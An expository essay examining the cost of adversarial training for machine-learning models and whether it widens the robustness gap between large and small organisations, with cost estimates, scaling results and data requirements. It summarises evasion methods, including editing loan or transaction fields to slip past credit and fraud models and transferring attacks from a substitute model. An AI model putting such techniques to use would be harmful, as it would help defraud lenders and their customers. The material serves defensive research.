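# The cost of robust machine-learning defences and the gap between large and small organisations

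## The argument and the terms it needs

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to mislead it. Researchers have worked on it since about 2013, mostly with models that classify images, and stronger attacks have since defeated many of the defences they proposed. The defence with the best record, adversarial training, multiplies the computing needed to train a model. That computing costs money, which leads to the argument that small organisations fall further behind large ones because only the large ones can pay for protection.

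A small online lender might use a model to predict which applicants will repay. Applicants cannot change their repayment history, but they report their own income and loan purpose. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested how far changes to such details can mislead a model. They used nearly 400,000 loans from the Lending Club platform and limited the attacks to details an applicant could plausibly change, such as income, debt ratio, loan purpose and postcode. On unaltered applications, their transformer, a type of neural network, caught 76% of the borrowers who later defaulted. It caught 66% under one standard attack and about half under another, which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision.

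Retraining the model on a mixture that included altered applications raised the share of defaulters it caught to 94% under the first attack and 73% under the second. On unaltered applications, the share fell only slightly, to 74%. The 94% looks too good, since the model does better under attack than without one. The authors explain that the attack shifts the fields by a fixed amount, and the model partly learned to recognise the shift. Retraining did not help at all against crude random corruption of the fields. The authors also describe their attacks as stylised, because a real borrower has to get past a lender's verification.

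Fraud models have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony edited fraudulent transactions that a model had correctly flagged until the model let them through, changing only fields that a customer can edit. The attack always worked on their own experimental model. It worked 13.6% of the time on a deployed production system, which may be enough for a fraudster who can keep trying. Avoiding neural networks does not help much either. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph showed in 2016 that an attacker can also fool gradient-boosted decision trees, a common choice in credit scoring, according to *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025).

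### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. What counts as slight depends on the data. For a photograph, researchers usually cap the change to each pixel, but a loan application has no equally obvious measure of change. The method in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) puts most of the change into fields of little importance, and Cartella and colleagues steered their changes away from the fields that human investigators usually check.

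NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the use of such inputs against a trained model an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training. NIST also sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the design of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between. The main attacks on the loan model were white-box. The attempt on the production system was gray-box. The Sony team assumed the attacker had the training data but not the model, built a substitute model from the data, and tried the examples that fooled it on the production system.

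Few outsiders will ever know a small lender's model completely, so white-box tests, which assume that knowledge, probably exaggerate the danger the lender usually faces. Researchers still use them because they show the worst case, and because the Sony result suggests that secrecy alone is a poor defence.

### Adversarial training and how to score it

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it during training. It is the main kind of robust training, the wider term for any training that aims to make a model resist adversarial inputs. The standard version comes from Madry and colleagues in 2017. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, write it as follows, here with the limit on the change spelled out:

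$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* an input from the data *D*, *y* its correct answer and δ the change that the attacker makes. The loss ℓ grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ε is the most that any single pixel or field may change. The inner part of the formula finds the permitted change that does the most harm to each input. The outer part adjusts the model to make its average loss on those worst cases as small as possible. For small colour photographs the usual ε is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of brightness. The loan study used a tenth of each field's range, which is not obviously a small change for a field like income.

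Finding the exact worst case is impractical for most networks, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. It begins with a small random change to the input. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel or field should move to raise the loss, takes a short step that way, and pulls the change back if it has gone past ε. With step size α and Π for the pulling back, one step is

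$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big[\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

and PGD repeats it *K* times. Every step needs a full pass forward and backward through the network, about as much work as one ordinary training update. Training against *K*-step PGD therefore takes roughly *K* + 1 times the computation of ordinary training, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, point out. With seven steps that makes eight times. Researchers count the computation in FLOPs, single floating-point operations. An organisation that rents it usually pays by the GPU-hour, the use of one graphics processor for one hour.

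Two scores describe the resulting model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack. The two can differ widely. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Shafahi and colleagues report that an ordinary model had 95% clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy against 20-step PGD.

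A model is robust on an input only if it classifies that input correctly under every permitted change, and nobody can try them all. Measured robustness therefore depends on the attack, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is by missing changes that would have worked. Most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some white-box and some black-box, that needs no tuning by hand. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard on it, and they invite outsiders to try other attacks where AutoAttack may have overestimated robustness. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 models on the leaderboard's largest track, which uses CIFAR-10 and the 8/255 limit. They average 87% clean and 53% robust accuracy. An organisation that pays for this defence gets only partial protection, since even the most robust model, with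 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, gets about a quarter of the pictures wrong under attack.

### The argument in four premises

The argument about large and small organisations runs like this:

1. Robust models cost much more to make than ordinary ones.
2. Much of that cost is fixed, so it weighs more on small users.
3. Small organisations must bear the cost themselves.
4. Small organisations are worse off without the defence.

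Therefore costly defences widen the protection gap, the difference between large and small organisations in how well their models withstand attack. (A small organisation, in official statistics, is usually one with 10 to 49 employees.)

A cost is fixed if it does not depend on how much an organisation uses the model. If robust training adds $10,000 to the price of a loan model, a lender that scores 5,000 applications in the model's lifetime pays an extra $2 for each, while a bank that scores five million pays an extra fifth of a cent. The salary of the engineer who sets up the training is also a fixed cost. The bank may well train a larger model on more data, which would raise its own costs and shrink the difference.

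The premise that small organisations must bear the cost themselves fails where someone else has already paid it. Many organisations rent, download or build on a supplier's model instead of training one from scratch. They get an inherited defence, meaning whatever protection the supplier's work has given the model. They may also be able to add a guard model, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. *RobustBench* offers open access to more than 80 robust models, but these classify images and are no use to a lender.

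Whether an organisation is worse off without robust training depends on the attacker and on what else the organisation does. A lender loses by going without it only if someone attacks its model, knows enough to succeed, and meets no other obstacle. Niewzwaag and colleagues advise lenders to combine adversarial training with plausibility checks and verification against outside sources. A lender that insists on seeing a payslip makes it much harder to lie about income, whether or not its model is robust.

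The argument also depends on an unstated fifth premise, that large organisations pay for robust training. If the banks do not pay for it either, everyone is exposed and no gap opens, however expensive the defence is.

Fairness between organisations differs from fairness between the classes or groups that one model serves. Richards, Raff and Matuszek (2023) ask about the second kind in *Measuring Equality in Machine Learning Security Defenses*: "for whom do these defenses defend?" In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model recognised 67% of automobiles under attack but only 17% of cats. Even the richest company's model can have this kind of disparity, and fixing it would not make robust training more affordable for a small firm.

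### Where the argument comes from

Parts of the argument appear in technical papers, mostly in opening or closing remarks. Shafahi and colleagues wrote that "few can afford to adopt" adversarial training, and hoped that their cheaper version would bring it "within reach for organizations with modest compute resources." Debenedetti and colleagues observed that the best-performing models are often very large and come from industrial labs with big computing budgets. In *SORA*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues call the cost of robust training "a major barrier to its widespread adoption" and say that it leaves many real-world systems vulnerable.

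The three teams compared ways of training models on public image datasets, and none measured a gap between organisations. Two of them were also presenting a method that needs less computation, which gave them a reason to emphasise how much the usual one requires. The remark about industrial labs concerns the top of a research leaderboard, so it is some evidence about research budgets but very little about whether a bank's fraud model is safer than a credit union's.

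A high cost, a barrier to entry and a gap that grows over time are different things, and each needs its own evidence. A high cost is a sum of money or a ratio, such as eight times the computing of ordinary training. Whether that ratio keeps anyone out depends on how much computing ordinary training takes. Eight afternoons on one rented graphics processor, instead of one, will hardly stop a lender, but eight months on a large cluster, instead of one, probably will. The cost is a barrier only when organisations that want the defence go without it because of the price, and finding that out requires studying organisations. They may instead lack staff who know how to do the work, in which case cheaper computing would not help them much.

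"Widen" is ambiguous as well. It can mean that the gap is larger than it would be if the defence were cheap, or that it is larger than it was some years ago. The four premises, together with the assumption that large organisations do pay, support the first reading. The second requires either that large organisations improve faster than small ones or that the price rises relative to small organisations' budgets. Suppose that over five years robust accuracy rises from 50% to 70% for the models of large organisations and from 30% to 50% for those of small ones. The gap is still 20 points, although the price of the defence may have been a real barrier throughout. Showing a trend would require testing the models of both groups with comparable attacks in at least two different years.

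## How much computing robust training takes

Researchers who train robust models on CIFAR-10 usually attack each picture with ten steps of PGD. By the *K* + 1 rule, robust training then takes 11 times as much computing as ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the operations and found that it takes 9 times as much. The rule gives a higher figure because it treats every attack step as a full training update, although an attack step takes less work.

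### Counting the passes

A forward pass runs a picture through the network to get an answer. In ordinary training, the backward pass then works out how each weight in the network should change, and it takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. One training update therefore costs about three forward passes. An attack step changes the picture and leaves the weights alone, so it can skip about half of the backward pass and costs only two. *K* attack steps followed by one update cost 2*K* + 3, and the ratio to ordinary training is

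$$\frac{2K+3}{3} = 1 + \frac{2K}{3}$$

That gives 5.7 for seven steps and 7.7 for ten. Bartoldson and colleagues got 9 because they used TRADES, a popular variant that also penalises differences between a model's predictions on the altered and unaltered versions of a picture. The ten attack steps take 20 forward passes. The attack also needs the model's predictions on the unaltered pictures, which adds one. Computing the loss adds two, and the final backward pass adds four because it covers twice as many pictures. The total is 27 forward passes, against three for ordinary training.

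Measured time and energy do not closely match the formula's predictions. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports 19.25 seconds for an ordinary pass through the training pictures and 123.85 seconds for a pass with a 20-step attack, on one consumer graphics card. The second pass took 6.4 times as long, where the formula predicts 14. Ordinary training probably left the card idle some of the time, waiting for data. *Evaluating Sustainability and Social Costs of Adversarial Training in Machine Learning* (Hasan, Shahid and Imteaj, 2024) found a ratio higher than predicted, using a one-step attack on pictures of handwritten digits and a cloud machine with no graphics processor. Ordinary training took 0.0055 kilowatt-hours and adversarial training about 0.018, or 3.2 times as much, where the formula predicts 1.7. In runs that small, overheads can easily outweigh the computation that the formula counts.

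### The claim of 100 to 1,000 times

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) put the multiplier far higher in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They write that robust training "can easily be 100 times to over 1000 times as expensive computationally", and that an ordinary model costs $40 to $100,000. For a $100,000 model, a multiplier of nine gives a cost of $900,000, which a medium-sized company might conceivably pay, while a multiplier of a thousand gives $100 million.

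For their figure they cite *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, which introduced the standard method. That method does not lead to such a multiplier. By the count above, a ratio of 100 would take about 150 attack steps on every picture, and a ratio of 1,000 about 1,500. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levels off after a small number of steps, so most of those steps would achieve nothing. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on a handful of test pictures, but to study where attacks end up, not to train a model.

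Comparing an ordinary model with a record-breaking robust one does give a ratio in the hundreds. Training an ordinary CIFAR-10 model might involve 200 passes through the 50,000 training pictures, or 10 million pictures in all. Training the best model from Bartoldson and colleagues used 500 million, with 9 times as much computing for each. That makes 450 times the computing, before allowing for a larger network. Raff and colleagues may therefore be roughly right about this gap. For adding adversarial training to a model that an organisation would train anyway, the measurements support a multiplier of about 3 to 9.

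### What ten times the computing buys

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 robust models on CIFAR-10, which took more than 10,000 GPU-hours. They varied the size of the network, the loss, the number of attack steps (from one to ten), the length of training and the use of a million synthetic pictures. They then sorted the runs into 19 groups by the amount of computing, took the most robust model in each group, and fitted a curve. With *C* for the computing in FLOPs, they found

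$$\text{robust accuracy} \propto C^{\,0.01}$$

Using ten times as much computing multiplies robust accuracy by 10 to the power 0.01, or about 1.02, which would raise a model at 65% to only about 66.5%. The exponent is rounded to two decimals, so the true gain could be anything from 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points. The electricity bill grows almost as fast as the computing, with an exponent of 0.95, so the same tenfold increase makes the bill about nine times as large.

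The curve explains 76% of the variation between the groups but covers only a hundredfold range of computing. The best of the 320 models reached 60% robust accuracy, compared with the record of 71% at the time. The team also found clearly better returns with synthetic pictures than without them, which suggests that the curve depends on the supply of data as well as on computing.

Bartoldson and colleagues had far more synthetic data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters (the adjustable weights) on 5 million to 100 million pictures from image generators of varying quality. To the results they fitted a formula for the loss:

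$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but each further increase reduces them by less. *E* is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. Better synthetic images lower *E*, but the formula predicts that even with perfect images, robust accuracy levels off at about 90%.

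The team used the formula to plan its own runs and found that earlier record-holders had wasted computing on networks too large for the amount of training. The team matched the previous best result with 20% fewer FLOPs. With the same computing as that earlier result, a network less than a third the size scored about a point higher. The largest run used 300 million different synthetic images and over 10²¹ FLOPs, and reached 73.7% robust accuracy, three points above the old record. The top model in Bunzel's 2026 count of the leaderboard scores less than two points higher.

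Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, a billion times as much as their best run. Debenedetti and colleagues' exponent gives nearly the same result, with a billionfold increase in computing raising performance from 73.7% to 90.7%. Some of that agreement must be luck, given the rounding, but both teams find that adding computing alone is not a practical way to reach human performance.

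Part of the ceiling on robust accuracy comes from the test itself. Three members of the team and GPT-4 judged the 2,629 altered pictures that the team's best model had misclassified, and concluded that 727 no longer clearly showed what the label said. Leaving those out raises the model's score to 79.5%. Three people are a small panel, but the finding suggests that the last gains in robust accuracy on this benchmark may not be worth pursuing, however much computing is available.

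### From operations to dollars

Bartoldson and colleagues equate 10³⁰ FLOPs with about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the H100 class, Nvidia's widely rented data-centre chip. That is 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each processor, so 10²¹ FLOPs would take about 660 GPU-hours. Real training never runs at full speed, because the processor spends time moving data. If it runs at 40% of full speed, a reasonable guess for well-tuned code, the job takes about 1,650 GPU-hours.

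H100 rental prices differ by a factor of six between providers. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a page from the rental marketplace Akash, gives an on-demand range of about $2 to $12 per GPU-hour, with a market median near $3.39. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025, updated October 2026) puts Amazon's list price for prepaid blocks at $5.97. One-year contracts cost less, but their price rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The estimates below apply these prices to the computing that Bartoldson and colleagues report, with GPUs running at 40% of full speed.

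| Job | FLOPs | GPU-hours | At $2.35 | At $3.39 | At $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best robust CIFAR-10 model | 10²¹ | 1,650 | $3,900 | $5,600 | $9,900 |
| All the runs in the study | 10²² | 16,500 | $39,000 | $56,000 | $99,000 |
| Human performance (projected) | 10³⁰ | 1.65 trillion | $3.9 trillion | $5.6 trillion | $9.9 trillion |

The FLOP counts for the model and the study are lower limits, so the true costs are somewhat higher. Even so, training a model that held the world record in 2024 would cost about as much as a used car. The lowest prices in the table, for one-year contracts, are the hardest for a small buyer to use. A one-year contract on a single H100 comes to about $20,600, nearly four times the price of the run at the market median, although the buyer would have time for five such runs. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity, which is rented by the hour, was sold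 out in early 2026, and a shortage like that probably hurts occasional customers most.

Electricity costs little compared with renting processors. One large run took Debenedetti and colleagues more than 16 days on four V100s, an older Nvidia processor, or at least 1,536 GPU-hours. At the chip's rated 250 watts, plus the 58% the team adds for cooling and other overheads, the run used about 610 kilowatt-hours. That much electricity would cost $73 at the US average rate they use, and generating it would emit about a third of a tonne of carbon dioxide. Renting the same processors would have cost about $3,900 at Google's December 2023 price of $2.55 an hour each, the price used in *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Meyers, Reza Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024).

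### Larger pictures and larger models

CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels square, and few businesses classify pictures that small. Researchers usually train networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, at 224 pixels square. Each picture then has 49 times as many pixels, but the computing does not have to rise 49-fold, because the robust networks used on CIFAR-10 do a lot of computing for such small pictures. The ones Debenedetti and colleagues tested need between 10.5 billion and 77.6 billion operations for one forward pass. ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, needs about 8 billion because it shrinks the picture early on.

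By these numbers, training ResNet-50 with ten-step PGD for 90 passes through ImageNet takes an estimated 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At the speed and median price above, that is 36 GPU-hours and about $120. If the code ran four times slower, the training would still cost less than $500. Smaller jobs cost almost nothing. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that full PGD training of a small network took 37 minutes on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, and under four hours on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of downsized photographs.

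Yet researchers still say that robust training on ImageNet takes too much computing. *Generalist++* (2025) attributes the scarcity of adversarial training on large datasets to "substantial computational cost" and cuts the attack from ten steps to three. *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) gives the same reason why most methods had only been tried on small images. Researchers have to train dozens of models to compare methods, often for 300 passes through the data instead of 90, while a company may need only one model. The complaint is fair for a university laboratory but less relevant to a firm with a single model to protect.

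Robust training becomes expensive with very large models. A vision transformer is a network that cuts each picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per patch. If a model with a billion parameters and 256 patches per picture processes a billion pictures during training, ordinary training takes about 2,500 GPU-hours and costs $8,600 at the median price. Ten-step PGD raises that to about 19,400 GPU-hours and $66,000. Teams working at this scale therefore use fewer attack steps. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) mostly used one step, and its larger networks still needed 32 or 64 cores of Google's own AI processors.

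Increasing scale has improved robustness more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a very large transformer, trained on the web collection DataComp-1B, that beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, from the 2025 vision conference ICCV, reports 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet and attributes it to larger models and more synthetic images. Both teams also changed the training method, so the gains did not come from computing alone. But earlier ImageNet models were small and trained on little data, so they may have had more to gain from added scale. An organisation with a large budget could therefore buy a real advantage on full-size photographs, at least for some years, that it could not buy on CIFAR-10.

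*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also finds that larger models are more robust. Across a range of vision models, the share of successful attacks fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. That average includes random noise, masks and image corruption, which are much weaker attacks than PGD, so the result does not contradict the tiny exponent on CIFAR-10. Returns still diminish, since each further 13-point drop requires a model ten times larger.

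One result on how this burden changes with the size of a language model comes from *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), which reanalysed public data on text classifiers built from the Pythia family of models. The computing needed to bring the success rate of attacks below 10% grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger thus needed about four times as much computing for its defence. The computing needed to build the model in the first place grew faster, so the defence took up a smaller share of the total in larger models. If this holds more widely, robust training is a relatively smaller burden for the organisations that train the largest models. The evidence is tentative because it comes from one family of classifiers and a training recipe that changed with size.

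### Failed runs and tuning

The price of a single training run doesn't include the runs that preceded it. Bartoldson and colleagues made 238 training runs using over 10²² FLOPs in total, about ten times what their best model took. Debenedetti and colleagues used 10,000 GPU-hours, which would rent for about $25,000 at the V100 price. A company that copies a published recipe does not have to repeat all these runs, but its model can still fall short of the published result. Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt one leading method from the paper and its code, checked their settings carefully, and got 59.92% robust accuracy, while the original paper reported 63.58%. Based on their own curve, closing that gap with computing alone would take hundreds of times as much computing, so someone who knows how to get the details right may help more than a very large computing budget.

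Training can also fail. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, the researchers pre-trained with the attacker's changes limited to the usual 8/255 and found that their model was learning to read the right answer off those changes. They switched to a stronger two-step attack, but that run failed. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, the loss swung up and down during large runs, and the models overfit to the attacks used in training.

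Testing also takes a lot of computing. AutoAttack is so slow that both scaling studies used a faster 40-step PGD attack for many of their measurements. Models also go out of date, and Raff and colleagues point out that an organisation that retrains every quarter pays the extra cost of robust training each time. If a record-class CIFAR-10 run costs $5,600 and the experiments it needs cost ten times that, the first year with quarterly retraining costs about $78,000, more than two thirds of it for experiments.

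### Whether better hardware helps

Meyers and colleagues asked whether expensive processors produce more robust models, and did all their work on a $1,000 grant from Google. They compared the V100 with the older P100, at $1.60 an hour, and the L4, at $0.81, which Nvidia sells for running models rather than training them. On each processor, they trained one type of network on small images, with 1,000 trials to find good settings. They measured robustness as survival time, the expected time before an attack makes the model fail.

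The choice of processor changed survival time by only about 20% either way. The cheap L4 performed best, with survival 20% longer than on the V100 at a reported 75% lower cost. This evidence is weak because the study did not use adversarial training, and its one-step attack reduced accuracy to about the level of random guessing on every processor, so all the models being compared had failed. On the L4, the study also tested a separate defence that reduces the precision of the input. The safer interpretation is that faster hardware saves time but does not by itself make a model more robust, which removes one advantage that a rich organisation might seem to have.

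Attackers need less computing than defenders. In the same experiments, attacking a picture usually took less computing than training on one, and 100 pictures were enough for a successful attack, while training needed tens of thousands. In his doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) reports that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, meaning the work grows only in proportion to the size of the job. He also proposes a way for defenders to spot and reject weak models early.

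### Small and large budgets

Suppose two organisations train robust models on the same kind of data, and one has 100 times the computing of the other. By the CIFAR-10 curve, if the smaller one reaches 65% robust accuracy, the larger one reaches about 68%. An organisation that skips robust training may end up with a model that has zero robust accuracy, like the ordinary model of Shafahi and colleagues. Doing some robust training can therefore add more than 50 points, compared with the few points gained from 100 times the computing.

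Computing creates a large gap in protection between large and small organisations only where small ones can't afford it at all. That is unlikely for small image classifiers, or for a loan model, which is smaller still, because the extra computing costs between a few dollars and a few thousand. It is much more likely for a model with a billion parameters, where the defence adds about $57,000 to each training run. A team that needs ten runs to get it right would spend over half a million dollars more than on ordinary training. Few firms with 10 to 49 employees could justify that, but few of them train models of that size from scratch.

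## What robustness costs in data and accuracy

Robust training usually needs more data than ordinary training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs. The price of renting processors doesn't reflect the extra data or the additional mistakes.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it classified almost every training picture correctly, even under attack. On new pictures, its accuracy was 87% without an attack and only 47% under one, so much of its resistance to attacks did not carry over. The researchers suspected that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, though plenty for ordinary training, were too few for robust training.

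### Why robust learning needs more examples

To test the idea, Schmidt and colleagues analysed artificial data simple enough for proofs. Each example *x* consists of *d* numbers and belongs to one of two classes, *y* = +1 or *y* = −1. It follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\; \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$$

One class centres on θ\* and the other on −θ\*. A typical entry of θ\* has a size of about 1, and every number in *x* carries independent noise with standard deviation σ. σ can be as large as a constant times *d* to the power ¼, which is enough to obscure the class signal in any single number. The attacker may change each number by up to ε.

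One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy, the same kind of classifier needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√*d*, unless ε is tiny.

Suppose *d* is a million, σ is 20, ε is ¼ and every entry of θ\* is +1 or −1. The classifier multiplies its one training example by the label and uses the result as a list of weights. To classify a new input, it multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and uses the sign of the total as the predicted class. For an input from the +1 class, the total is about 1,000,000, give or take 400,000, so it is negative, and the prediction wrong, less than 1% of the time. The weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out over a million numbers.

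An attacker can stop the noise from cancelling. Moving every input number by ¼ against the sign of its weight lowers the total by a quarter of the sum of the weights' sizes. With one training example, the weights average about 16 in size, so the attack subtracts 4 million from a total that averages about 1 million, and the classifier gets practically every input wrong. Averaging 26 examples makes the weights less noisy and reduces their average size to about 3.2. The attack then subtracts only about 810,000, which leaves 190,000, give or take 81,000, and the error under attack drops below 1%. Robustness thus takes 26 examples where ordinary accuracy takes one. If *d* were 100 million and σ were 63, ordinary accuracy would still need only one example, but robustness would need about 190.

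Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no method, however much computing it uses, does much better than guessing under attack if it has fewer than about ε²√*d* / log *d* examples. A few noisy examples reveal only a slight lean in each number towards one class or the other. The attacker can subtract exactly that lean, leaving no way to distinguish the two classes from the data. The theorem does not specify its constants, and the logarithm weakens it, so a better method might need far fewer than 26 examples in the case above.

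How much extra data robustness requires also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every number is either +1 or −1, rounding each number to the nearer of the two undoes any small change, and one example is enough again. Rounding also greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are almost pure black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. Colour photographs therefore seem to be a hard case, and results from them may overstate how many examples other kinds of data require.

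### Doing without labels

Labelled data cost more than raw data because someone has to label them. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) calls the need for larger datasets "a key hurdle" to deploying robust models where labels are expensive. It also reports that adding unlabelled images to a set of 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, more than 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images.

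In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues explain why this works. A robust model must give the same answer for an input and for slightly altered versions of it, and a trainer can enforce this without knowing the right answer. They train an ordinary model on the labelled data, use it to predict labels for the unlabelled data, and then run adversarial training on both sets. For the Gaussian data above, they prove that the number of labels needed for ordinary accuracy is also enough for robust accuracy, given plenty of unlabelled examples. Their guarantee requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the matching guarantee requires labelled ones, although the constants in such proofs are often larger than necessary.

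Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to the training data raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by seven percentage points. With those images, 8,000 labels were enough to beat a model trained only on the full set of 50,000 labelled images. On photographs of house numbers, adding 531,000 unlabelled images raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and including their true labels raised it by only another 0.4 points.

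The CIFAR-10 result depended on an unusually good supply of images. Carmon and colleagues took them from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and used a classifier to pick out the relevant ones. Training on the extra images still helped when half of them were irrelevant, but few organisations have a similar collection. The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive images.

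### Generated pictures

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced the missing photographs with artificial ones. They used an image generator trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, had an ordinary classifier label its output, and trained a robust model on the real and generated pictures together. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used almost the same procedure with a newer generator. The table compares the best CIFAR-10 results with those of models trained without the extra pictures.

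| Source | Extra pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 84.9% → 89.7% | 55.4% → 62.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | 85.3% → 88.7% | 57.1% → 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million from a better generator | 85.3% → 93.3% | 57.1% → 70.7% |

The two later teams also trained for much longer, so the generated pictures account for only part of the gain. An organisation can get most of the benefit without tens of millions of pictures, let alone the 300 million used in the 2024 record run. In shorter runs with a smaller network, Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.8% with 500,000 generated pictures, and to only 64.5% with 50 million.

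Gowal and colleagues show that generated pictures can be as good as real ones if the classifier that labels them is accurate, the generator doesn't produce adversarial examples by accident, and its output covers the full range of real pictures. In practice the method works despite considerable error. A labelling classifier with only 74% accuracy still gave a robust model that beat the previous record. Even blurry smears of colour, drawn from a normal distribution fitted to each class, added almost a point. On full-size ImageNet photographs, however, pictures from a much better generator added only 0.9 points.

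### Who can use this route

The extra data are nearly free for common kinds of image. Gowal and colleagues released their models and generated datasets, and Wang and colleagues used a published generator for CIFAR-10, so a small firm that sorts everyday photographs can download much of what it needs.

An organisation with unusual images has to train its own generator, and the results vary. On Tiny-ImageNet, Wang and colleagues trained a generator on that dataset alone, and its pictures raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%. A generator trained on all of ImageNet, which includes the Tiny-ImageNet pictures and many more, raised it to 31.3%, so most of the benefit came from data outside the small dataset. A hospital with a few thousand scans of a rare condition has no equivalent of ImageNet, so it might see only the smaller gain. But the method can still work with a small dataset. CIFAR-100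 has just 500 training pictures per class, and a generator trained only on those pictures helped to raise robust accuracy from 30% to nearly 43%.

Many small organisations work with tables rather than images. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested more than 200 neural networks on five tabular datasets, covering credit scoring, phishing, malware, network intrusions and survival in intensive care. Their attacks could only make changes that left the data logically possible, so a web address could not become shorter than the host name inside it. The table shows the share of critical cases, such as bad loans or phishing addresses, that one of the five network designs caught before and after adversarial training, without generated training data.

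| Dataset | Rows | Unaltered inputs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 1,220,092 | 69.5% → 73.9% | 7.9% → 70.3% |
| Intensive-care survival | 91,713 | 75.5% → 77.3% | 45.9% → 65.1% |
| Phishing | 11,430 | 93.6% → 93.9% | 8.9% → 56.7% |

These scores appear to count only the critical class, so they do not show whether the robust models also raise more false alarms. Adversarial training clearly helped this design on a dataset of only 11,430 rows, and on phishing it helped all five designs. Failures were most common on credit scoring, although it had by far the most data. Each of the five designs was trained on about 915,000 loans. Two became robust, one barely improved, and two collapsed, including one that caught no bad loans. One design also collapsed on the network-intrusion data, and another got worse on the intensive-care data, with or without an attack. For tables like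 these, getting the training to work may be a bigger problem than finding enough data.

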